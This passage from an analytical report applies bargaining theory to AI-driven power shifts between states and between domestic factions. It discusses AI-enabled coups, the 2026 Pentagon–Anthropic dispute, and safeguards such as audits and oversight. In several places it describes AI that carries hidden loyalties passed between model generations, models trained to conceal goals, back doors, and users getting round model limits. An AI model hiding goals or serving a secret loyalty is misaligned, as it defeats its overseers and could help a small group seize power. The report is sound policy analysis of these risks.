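Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. Governments can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in code and data, so they may assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer fast development, provided that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results or the amount of computing power in use. The resulting AI might help prevent wars by showing leaders how a rival would be likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

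Brundage is more worried about speed. The Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might attack on incomplete information because it thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, though in this report's terms an attack on a rival still developing AI that could threaten the deterrent would usually be preventive. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for people to stop them.

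Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

The bargaining model supports Brundage on speed, since a declining side may accept a slow shift in power but would fight to prevent a sudden one. Kreps is right that hidden progress can lead to mistaken attacks, as it may have done in Iraq. But openness would not solve the commitment problem, because if both governments could see that one would soon be dominant, the other would have a better-informed reason to attack.

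Kreps's fast and open race is therefore safest if the rivals expect to finish at about the same time. If one is well ahead, safety depends more on whether the other can credibly threaten to stop it or still trusts its own nuclear deterrent. Slow progress that both sides could see would avoid most of these difficulties, but neither government can be sure that the other will go slowly.

### What leaders believe

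Mueller argues that a race leads to war only if leaders come to want an attack and decide that it is worth the risk. Both steps depend on what they expect AI to do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain invincible weapons could attack even if Fearon is correct about nuclear deterrence.

Mistaken beliefs can also prevent an attack. Delaney notes that doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If they are wrong, China might not notice the danger until it is too late to act. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first because they expect China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. These beliefs would give China less reason to attack in advance,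 though they would not make the shift in power any smaller.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran on how the American government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They did not have to live with the consequences, so they may have been bolder than real officials would be. But the finding fits Mueller's view that expectations alone can raise the risk.

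Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AI will transform the world, they may also persuade them that it is worth attacking a rival. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, though he recognises that AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims because they want investment.

A government could also make its own AI harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this, along with ways to counter a rival's new weapons, so that the United States can survive the transition whichever country is ahead. A state that could absorb a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to fear one. But hardening data centres also makes it harder for a rival to stop a bid for dominance, and Mueller notes that a state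 cannot make its AI both as safe as possible from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure others. (Other proposals for making restraint credible raise questions of their own.)

### Which restraints exist inside a country

Nuclear retaliation has no obvious counterpart inside a country. A party or an army faction cannot threaten its opponents with destruction on that scale, because carrying out the threat would destroy its own supporters too. The nearest equivalent is the threat of civil war, which requires enough people willing and able to fight.

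Preventive action may also be much less destructive at home. A state might have to risk war to stop a foreign AI project, but a government can send police to a domestic data centre or order a company to hand over its models. A smaller shift in power could therefore make such a move worthwhile. A government can inspect a company's computers more easily than a foreign power can, but this does little to reassure a faction that fears the government itself.

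Factions have other protections that states lack. Courts can block an illegal order, and a party that loses an election may win the next one. Many soldiers, police officers and regional governments may also share control of force, and some of them could refuse to help seize power.

A faction that expects to lose power must judge whether these protections will survive the shift, just as a state must judge whether its nuclear weapons will still deter an attack. Fearon remarks that if AI could give its owner almost unlimited power, no means of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He argues that submarines, decoys and hidden bombs make it unlikely that AI would give one nuclear power such dominance over another, but these would not protect a domestic opposition from a government that used AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might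 have disobeyed it.

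## Domestic factions that expect AI to decide who rules

Someone who wants to rule a country illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to hold the capital, officials have to carry out decrees, and most other people have to keep working. Any of them can refuse, which helps protect parties that lose elections. If AI could do their work, a faction might expect that losing the next election would shut it out of power for good.

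### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. If developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without saying which comes first, the robots may carry out illegal orders that soldiers would have refused. This could matter long before an army automates all its forces, because a small force can carry out a coup if the rest of the army doesn't step in. In 1967, 60 troops were enough to overthrow the president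 of Dahomey.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might tell the company's research AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of AI. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until the army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, though Davidson and colleagues say the deception has so far been basic and easy to discover. They worry that auditors will fall behind if one company has much better AI than anyone else.

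A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years did. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The company's leaders, or officials who controlled it, could use that lead to break into military networks. They could also stay within the law for a long time, using AI to win elections, exploit loopholes and weaken the courts.

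In the models of coups during recessions, a faction's strength comes and goes, so its rival can hope to recover. A shift in power caused by AI might last, because new rulers could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually even their own supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company or country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulations.

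All of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report. AI has improved a great deal since then, but loyal AI becomes most dangerous only after governments and armies have handed much of their work to it. Davidson and colleagues also make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

### What winning a race would do at home

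Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the case for an American superintelligence project. Supporters argue that the first country to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others, so the United States must get there before China to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman accept the claim about military power for the sake of argument. They argue that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would then also be stronger than the rest of the country. A coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

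They doubt that existing checks would hold. For them to hold, a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system would take time and public scrutiny, but a country in a race would work quickly and in secret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence takes over the government or the army. An engineer could prepare for one by building a back door into the system, so a country's leaders might not know who would end up in control.

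Power over foreign rivals does not necessarily give a leader more power at home. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s did not help President Truman overrule Congress, because he could hardly use the bomb on his own country and he still relied on people who could refuse his orders. Superintelligence would threaten democracy at home mainly if it replaced the people who can refuse orders, and AI might do that long before it could defeat a nuclear power.

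### What four factions could lose

The bargaining theory suggests how different factions might react if they expected such a shift, but researchers have not observed these reactions.

A government would fear that its successor might use AI to watch opponents, enforce laws selectively and win every later election. Before that happened, it could give its allies the posts that oversee AI, replace officials with AI systems that put the president's orders first, or cancel an election. Judges, officials and officers could block many of these moves as long as people still held those jobs. A government that expects to lose office some day also has a reason to hold back, because its opponents would inherit any AI that obeys whoever is president. Davidson and colleagues see a precedent for this restraint in the American presidents who chose not to seek a third term. But this reason doesn't apply to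 a leader who thinks he can prevent any further transfer of power.

An opposition party would fear the same moves by the government. It may have little chance of taking power by force, so it would probably use whatever it controls, such as a legislature or some regional governments. It could cut funding for government AI, demand access to it, or threaten to prosecute officials who misuse it. A presidential veto or a lack of votes could stop the party. Some of these moves could also backfire. Officials who expect prosecution have more to lose by leaving office, and they may see a demand for oversight as an attempt to take control of the AI.

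Military leaders have influence because rulers need soldiers. These leaders would lose much of their influence if robots took orders directly from the president, just as officers in Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's model lose theirs when a new democracy reforms the army. They could delay buying such robots or insist that orders pass through several commanders. In an extreme case, they could stage a coup while they still had soldiers to lead. But coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Fear of foreign rivals might also persuade officers to accept robots that reduce their influence.

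The heads of an AI company would fear that the government might break it up, nationalise it or take its models. Their bargaining position may be strongest while the company is ahead, which gives them a reason to act early. They could make the company hard to replace, lobby for rules that hurt competitors, or conceal how capable its AI is. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose robots build an army of tiny drones after the government tries to break up his company. Today a government could send police to seize the computers, and employees could alert the public or refuse to help. These restraints would weaken if AI replaced the employees and the company built up its forces in secret.

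### When a ruler needs the developers he fears

A version of Roessler's coup–civil war trap might recur here. A ruler who wants the best AI for his army and ministries has to give its developers access to them, much as the rulers Roessler studied had to give posts to leaders from other regions. The developers could then install hidden loyalties or refuse to help at a critical moment. The ruler could exclude them and rely on a company he trusts more, but he might then have worse AI than his foreign rivals.

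This is an inference, and the comparison is far from exact. Unlike an excluded ethnic rival, who can go home and start a rebellion, an excluded company has no armed followers. The ruler has less to fear from throwing it out, so Roessler and Ohls's theory of power sharing implies that he would. The company is safe only until a competitor catches up or the government learns to run the models without it, because the ruler then no longer needs what it makes. A company that foresees this has its own reason to act early, for instance by making its AI hard to run without its staff.

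In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, showed part of this dilemma. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Claude was the only model the military used for its most sensitive work. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. A defence official told Axios that the problem was how good the company was.

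The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted Anthropic to drop its limits. PBS reported that Pentagon officials threatened to cancel the company's contract, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to gain more authority over its products. The label would push Anthropic out, while the act would keep its technology available on the government's terms. Hegseth chose the label on 27 February. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran hours later, with the help of Anthropic's tools. Anthropic said it would challenge the label in court.

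### Stated fears in 2026

In a statement reprinted in TechYes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff* (2026), Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This sounds like fear of a rival, but he was describing a supplier's power to refuse, not the power to decide who governs. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, but said no company would dictate how the military made its decisions.

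Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned about the government's unchecked use of AI, including surveillance that could track dissent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Each side therefore gave the other's control of AI as a reason to stand firm. This resembles the distrust in Roessler's theory, but a government may dislike any supplier that sets conditions, and a company may be protecting its reputation. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the Pentagon's threats a "chilling abuse of government power", and Duffy saw the label as a "power play" meant to destroy the company. These are outsiders' interpretations and don't show what Hegseth feared.

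President Trump has linked AI to power more directly. "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote in September 2026, in one of several posts described in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The rival he named was China, although he also attacked Amodei and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. A week later he vowed that "globalists" would never control superintelligence, according to *Trump* (Ward Clark, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. "Globalists" could mean foreign governments, international organisations or opponents at home, so the vow is weak evidence that he fears a domestic faction.

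In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Steven Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI, but Cash infers this belief from the president's language. Trump might want control because he fears what a rival would do with it, because he wants more power, or because he thinks Congress would slow American companies down.

Better evidence would come from what leaders said in private before they acted, from moves timed to precede an expected shift, or from admissions like the one Roessler heard in Sudan. Public statements about AI are less useful, because fear of a dangerous rival sounds like a respectable reason for wanting power, whether or not it is the real one.

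### How sure a faction would have to be

The earlier example of a faction in office can show how much its beliefs about AI might matter. An attempt to seize permanent control has a 60% chance of success and is worth 4.8 to the faction. Waiting is worth 5.5 if office keeps alternating and 1.9 if the faction loses office forever. Let q be the chance, in the faction's view, that AI will make its next loss of office permanent. Otherwise office alternates as before. Waiting is then worth

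5.5(1 − q) + 1.9q = 5.5 − 3.6q.

The faction does better by acting once q exceeds about 0.19, so it may seize power even if it thinks control of office will probably keep alternating. If its chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.4, acting is worth only 3.2, and q has to exceed about 0.64 before acting is the better choice.

| Chance that a seizure succeeds | Value of acting | When acting pays |
|---|---|---|
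| 0.2 | 1.6 | never |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | q above 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | q above 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | q above 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | always |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show how AI could add to the danger both by making a faction more afraid of losing office and by making a seizure of power more likely to succeed.

Even an opposition with few soldiers can be dangerous. Suppose it gets 0.1 per period while out of office and has a 20% chance of taking power by force. If it were certain that AI would keep it out forever, waiting would be worth 1 and fighting would be worth 1.6. It would fight if it thought the chance of permanent exclusion was above about 83%.

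Suppose also that the faction in office has one more period before it must leave, and will learn in that time whether AI will make its loss permanent. If it could seize power just as easily afterwards, waiting would be worth at least 5.32, so it would wait however worried it was. If its chance of success would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in the meantime, it would seize power immediately if q exceeded about 0.43. The danger is therefore greatest when a faction expects to lose its chance to seize power before it learns whether its loss would be permanent.

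### Striking first or joining together

Warnings about AI-enabled coups could make factions more afraid. In a discussion under an online summary of the coup report, one reader suggested that leaders who believed the report might make sure that any coup came from their own side, by installing allies to run or supervise the AI companies and moving against people they disliked. Someone replied that this amounted to staging a coup first. The first reader agreed that people who fear that the other side will seize power may start to want more power themselves.

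Another reply argued that this was a poor strategy. Only one person or a small, tight group can succeed, so any given faction will probably fail, and its allies may betray it. The faction would do better to join everyone else in preventing any coup. The first reader accepted this, but pointed out that leaders don't always recognize it. During the Cold War, both superpowers supported dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

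The argument for joining together works well if the factions are evenly matched. If five factions each had a 20% chance of winning a struggle that would destroy a fifth of all benefits, each could expect 16% of the original benefits from fighting and 20% from an equal division. But a president who already commands the army may have much better odds. The other factions could reduce his chances by agreeing to resist together, as citizens do in Weingast's account of democracy. They would then face a commitment problem of their own, because a member that gained control of the best AI might no longer need its partners.

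*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also warns that efforts to prevent a takeover could "trigger a scramble for power", in which people might try to seize power to "preempt" others who seem to be consolidating theirs. Such a move would usually be preventive rather than preemptive. 80,000 Hours adds that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The same safeguard may therefore reassure one faction and alarm another.

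### Why the model may not fit

The example has one faction and one rival, but a real country has many more. The United States has several leading AI companies, 50 state governments and two parties whose members often disagree. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is much more likely if a single project leads in AI. If several companies have similar systems, no faction can easily keep the best AI for itself. Having many actors doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a change of alliance can shift power quickly, as it did among the Soviet leaders after Lenin's death.

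A faction may also be unsure who will win. The faction in the example knows that it is about to lose office. If it instead faced an election whose winner would use AI to rule forever, it would accept the election if it had at least a 36% chance of winning, because it might be the one to keep power. (A faction that fears permanent defeat more than it values permanent rule would need a higher chance.) Many politicians may have no clear idea which side AI will help. Oliphant (2026) wrote in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on in AI.

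A leader who thinks AI is overrated has no reason to fear a rival who controls it. But a leader can doubt that AI will escape human control and still think it will give great power to the people who control it. Trump has called himself the "Hoax Buster" on AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*), but his remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he holds both views. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who scoff at apocalyptic warnings about AI but distrust the largest AI companies.

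Factions can often protect themselves by legal means. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, even though Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they did. So control of Congress can still change hands, and an opposition that fears the government's use of AI has options besides force.

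A law might prevent the power shift itself. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the AI industry. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, according to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026). If the ban worked, factions would not have to trust each other's promises about how they would use superintelligence, though they would still have to trust the government not to build it in secret.

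80,000 Hours notes that people who want to use AI to gain power might hold back if they thought it could turn on them. Suppose that in the example there is a one-in-five chance that the AI turns on the faction after a successful seizure and leaves it with nothing. The value of acting then falls from 4.8 to 3.84, and the faction waits unless q exceeds about 0.46.

Some leaders would seize power even if they feared no rival. Davidson and colleagues list personal ambition and ideology among the possible motives, along with the belief that not seizing power would lead to catastrophe. They think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants only a moderate amount of power. A leader may also want obedient AI just to get more done. An AI-assisted coup would therefore point to a commitment problem only if there were also evidence that its leaders feared a rival's future power and would otherwise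 have kept sharing office.

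## What could make promises about the use of AI believable

In the earlier example, a faction about to lose office for good could try to seize permanent control, with a 60% chance of success. It will wait only if it is guaranteed at least 0.42 of the benefits in each later period. Its opponent would gain by promising this much.

Once the opponent held office and controlled the best AI, it could cut the payment to 0.1 and gain 0.32 in every period, or 3.2 in total. The faction can therefore believe the promise only if the opponent would lose at least 3.2 by breaking it, or will be unable to break it.

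### Why ordinary penalties may be too small

Patell and Guest look at both possibilities for the United States and its foreign rivals. They consider a US promise never to "trample" another country, meaning never to threaten its survival.

One obstacle is that a penalty that would hurt a country today may mean little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The same could happen with the faction's opponent. If AI made control of the state ten times as valuable, the opponent would gain about 32 by breaking the promise. A penalty of 5 would have been more than enough to deter the opponent before, but it no longer would be.

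The other obstacle is that leaders' aims can change. Voters may replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, or the prospect of dominance may make the same president more ambitious. No official has ever held so much power, so rivals can learn little from officials' past behavior. Suppose a rival would lose 3 units from war and 10 if the United States used its dominance against it. If the rival's only protection is the good intentions of American leaders, it does better to attack once it sees more than a 30% chance that those intentions will change.

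### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal makes a promise more believable because of what it costs the side making the promise. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a state bears the cost and whether it can avoid or recover that cost by keeping its word.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Can restraint avoid or recover it? | Example |
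|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | yes | a public promise that would embarrass leaders who broke it |
| Sunk cost | now | no | mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | later | no | maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | now | yes | a deposit that the state loses if it attacks |

Sunk costs do not help here, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a cautious one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose that dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a cautious one, and that either would lose 3 in a war. To prevent the war, the aggressive state would accept a sunk cost of up to 13, but the cautious state only up to 3. The aggressive state will therefore accept any cost that the cautious one will. Installment costs have the same defect, since the state incurs them however it behaves.

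Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 10. Even an aggressive state would then keep its word, so its rival would not need to know whether the state was aggressive. But Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

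Patell and Guest add that such a penalty could fail if leaders' aims change. In their model, though, a penalty of 10 deters even aggressive leaders, so replacing cautious leaders with aggressive ones would not make it fail. The new leaders would have to value dominance at more than 10. Large penalties are therefore somewhat more robust than Patell and Guest suggest, although finding a large enough one remains difficult.

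Reducible costs have the advantage of not depending on what voters or allies think. A state that has put down a deposit loses it by attacking. For the promise to be believable, though, the deposit must be worth at least as much to the state as dominance.

### Taking away the option

A state could try to make a promise impossible to break, rather than making itself worse off if it breaks it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that cannot design new superweapons, or that could design them but always refuses. If this worked, rivals would no longer have to worry that a future president might break the promise.

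Keeping AI from helping to develop weapons would be hard. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge as AI becomes generally more capable, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Users often get AI to do things that its developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to remove its limits. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might do ordinary research that led to them.

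A rival would also have to check that the guarantee was real. It would need to test the AI it knew about and confirm that there was no other. The second task might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States, which Washington would probably resist.

Each generation of AI may help build the next, so the limits would have to be passed on each time. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous. If nobody could remove an AI's limits, it might also be impossible to correct the AI if it turned out to be faulty, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

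### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest list several measures that need no major technical breakthroughs. American diplomats could keep reassuring rivals, which would at least give fresh evidence as leaders changed. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes.

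Congress could also require presidents to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an automated attack that was over in an hour. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert action, and a new law would need to close that gap too.

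None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might be. Some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead rivals to think that such weapons were close.

A much more speculative idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This avoids a problem with a deposit of money, which the United States could wait to get back before breaking its promise. But a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

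Engineers might also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. The owner would have an incentive to fool such a weapon into unlocking, and the enemy to fool it into staying locked. A simpler version would shut down outside a set area. Another proposal is to disable important American systems automatically after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, because United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they do not claim that it should.

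The side that fears falling behind could make a promise too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI. The essay concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, but treats them as a start that negotiators could build on. In the bargaining model, a government that expected to lose everything would have little reason to honour such a pledge, even though that is when the pledge would matter most.

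### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Rivals may not be sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 80%, 60% and 70%, each conditional on the one before. It then sees a 34% chance of being trampled. If it would again lose 3 from war and 10 from being trampled, it attacks when that chance is above 30%. To prevent the attack, American restraint would only have to lower the last figure from 70% to 60%, which would bring the overall chance down to 29%.

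A promise may only have to last until the rival expects to catch up, for example in ten years, because the rival won't need protection after that.

The same reasoning applies to the faction in office. If it were certain that AI would make its defeat permanent, it would wait only if a safeguard had at least an 81% chance of keeping later elections fair. If it saw just a 30% chance of permanent defeat without a safeguard, one with a 35% chance of working would be enough.

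### Which safeguards would bind a faction at home

Some of Patell and Guest's measures look stronger inside a country, where courts and voters can punish a broken promise, but only while the governing faction still needs those courts and voters. Sunk costs are no more useful at home than abroad, since a party planning to rule forever would willingly accept them.

Meng and colleagues point out that without an institution, a challenger must threaten a revolt each time it wants a share of power. An institution lets the challenger keep its share unless the ruler acts to take it away. A safeguard against AI-enabled coups could help a rival in the same way.

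Davidson and colleagues propose many safeguards, and the five in the table cover most of what they propose. The table shows how well each would work as a commitment. These assessments apply the bargaining theory and were not made by Davidson and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What a rival could verify | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against AI helping with coups | company leaders, or a legislative majority if the rules are law | the wording, but not easily whether the AI obeys | raises the cost of breaking a promise |
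| Audits for hidden loyalties | company leaders, unless a law requires audits | a good deal, if its experts see the training data and code | raises the cost of breaking a promise |
| Shared access to capabilities | whoever controls the computers | its own access, but not whether someone has better AI | divides the gain |
| Several independent suppliers | the government that buys the AI | the contracts, but not every hidden link between suppliers | divides the gain |
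| Outside oversight | the government or a legislative majority | much more if its own members take part | raises the cost of breaking a promise |

Rules that limit what an AI will do come closest to guaranteeing a promise by removing the option to break it. An AI that reliably refused to help with a coup would replace the protection that soldiers and officials now provide by disobeying. But some steps towards a coup are legal, and others resemble ordinary work such as lobbying, so a single conversation may not reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to keep records of how people use AI and review them for patterns across conversations.

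A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it can put pressure on the supplier or look for another one. A rule written into several suppliers' contracts would be harder to escape.

Audits protect against secret loyalties but not against AI that openly obeys the president. Their effectiveness also depends on how much the auditors can see. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. After a successful audit, the auditors can take a digital fingerprint of the model and later check that nobody has changed it. An opposition party could keep its own copy of the fingerprint, but it would need access to the model in use to check it against that copy.

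A rival with shared access to the AI can use it to defend itself, for instance by spotting legal tricks or planning a campaign. But if the AI runs on the company's computers, the company can cut the rival off instantly. The arrangement then resembles Saudi Arabia's public jobs more than real power sharing. A rival that ran its own copy would be harder to cut off, but it might misuse the copy. Davidson and colleagues would give wide access to AI for strategic advice but restrict its use for weapons research, which several government bodies would monitor.

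If several companies supplied an army's robots, one disloyal company could not control the whole army. But if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to write their software, a hidden loyalty could end up in every system. Having many suppliers also would not restrain a president whom all the robots obeyed. To guard against that, Davidson and colleagues want orders to pass through several officials, so that nobody commands enough robots for a coup.

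Outside overseers can give a rival early warning. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information about AI with legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of a company's employees. They also suggest that AI should alert outsiders when someone asks it to help with a coup. A president with a majority in Congress could weaken legislative oversight, but he would have less control over courts and state governments.

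None of the five does much to slow the shift in power. Davidson and colleagues do advise armies not to deploy AI until it is far more reliable, which would slow the part of the shift that threatens soldiers' influence.

They accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but reply that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that the safeguards would prevent many such opportunities. Removing the safeguards would also harm other powerful people, who might resist. In the bargaining theory, the time needed to remove them matters too. If a leader needed a year, his rivals could still use their votes or soldiers against him during that year. They might also misread an innocent change to the rules as the first step towards a coup.

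### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should support limits while they do not know who will be able to seize power. Philosophers call this reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance. The hope is reasonable, but this uncertainty alone is not quite enough to make leaders support limits.

Suppose one of two evenly matched factions will gain permanent control, and the winner will get 0.9 per period and the loser 0.1. Each faction can expect 0.5 per period on average, the same as it would get if limits on AI kept them alternating in office. The factions have no reason to prefer the limits unless the struggle would do damage or they fear permanent defeat more than they value permanent rule.

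If the struggle would destroy 20% of all benefits, a faction supports limits as long as it thinks its chance of winning is below about 66%. Strict limits can also make AI less useful. If they reduced benefits by 10%, the threshold would fall to 58%.

A president who already commands the army might well put his chances above that. Two overconfident rivals might both reject the limits.

A faction's view can also change after it has agreed. A company that is behind its competitors has good reason to support shared access, and good reason to stop if it pulls ahead. Limits agreed before anyone knows who will win are themselves promises, so they need to be hard to remove by the time a winner emerges. Davidson and colleagues note that laws are difficult to pass and repeal, while companies can adopt and drop policies quickly. Factions that wait until the danger is obvious may have time only for company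 policies, which bind them least.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but some members had proposed one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would have government staff test models inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations.

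The SAFE AI Act could also slow the shift in power. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of its research. A slower shift might reassure factions that no promise could reassure. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current speed of AI progress.

An opposition party might see such evaluators as a check on AI companies but not on the president. The commerce secretary, who answers to the president, would almost immediately receive the power to issue emergency halts, long before most other measures began. A secretary could use this power to stop a coup by a company, or threaten to use it against a company that had refused a president's orders. The sponsors say they would limit the power to serious and immediate dangers and protect companies' right to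 due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The government's own use of AI is a separate problem. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) excluded "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the risks it covered. Trahan has since revised the bill. An exclusion like this could leave out legal steps a government might take to entrench itself using AI.

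State governments may give an opposition more protection, because the president does not appoint their officials. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful AI. Massachusetts could go further by requiring independent testing, which its Senate has approved but its House has not. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

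Congress could remove this protection. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

Evaluators may not yet know how to do their job, no matter who employs them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that the framework's audits and tests for severe risks relied on methods that did not exist. A rival would have little reason to trust such a test if it found no problems.

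Even so, prominent Democrats seem willing to give the executive branch more power over AI while Trump is president. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors see this as formalising what the administration already does, but Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in June Trump had only asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for a 30-day review. Democrats may fear the companies and their AI more than the president's control of a regulator, or they may expect to run the regulator themselves after the 2028 election.

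They would have more reason to trust the evaluators if the evaluators also reported to congressional committees, which include members of both parties. Democrats will lead those committees from January 2027, so they could demand the reports no matter who runs the Commerce Department. A president might still refuse to hand the reports over and leave the courts to decide.
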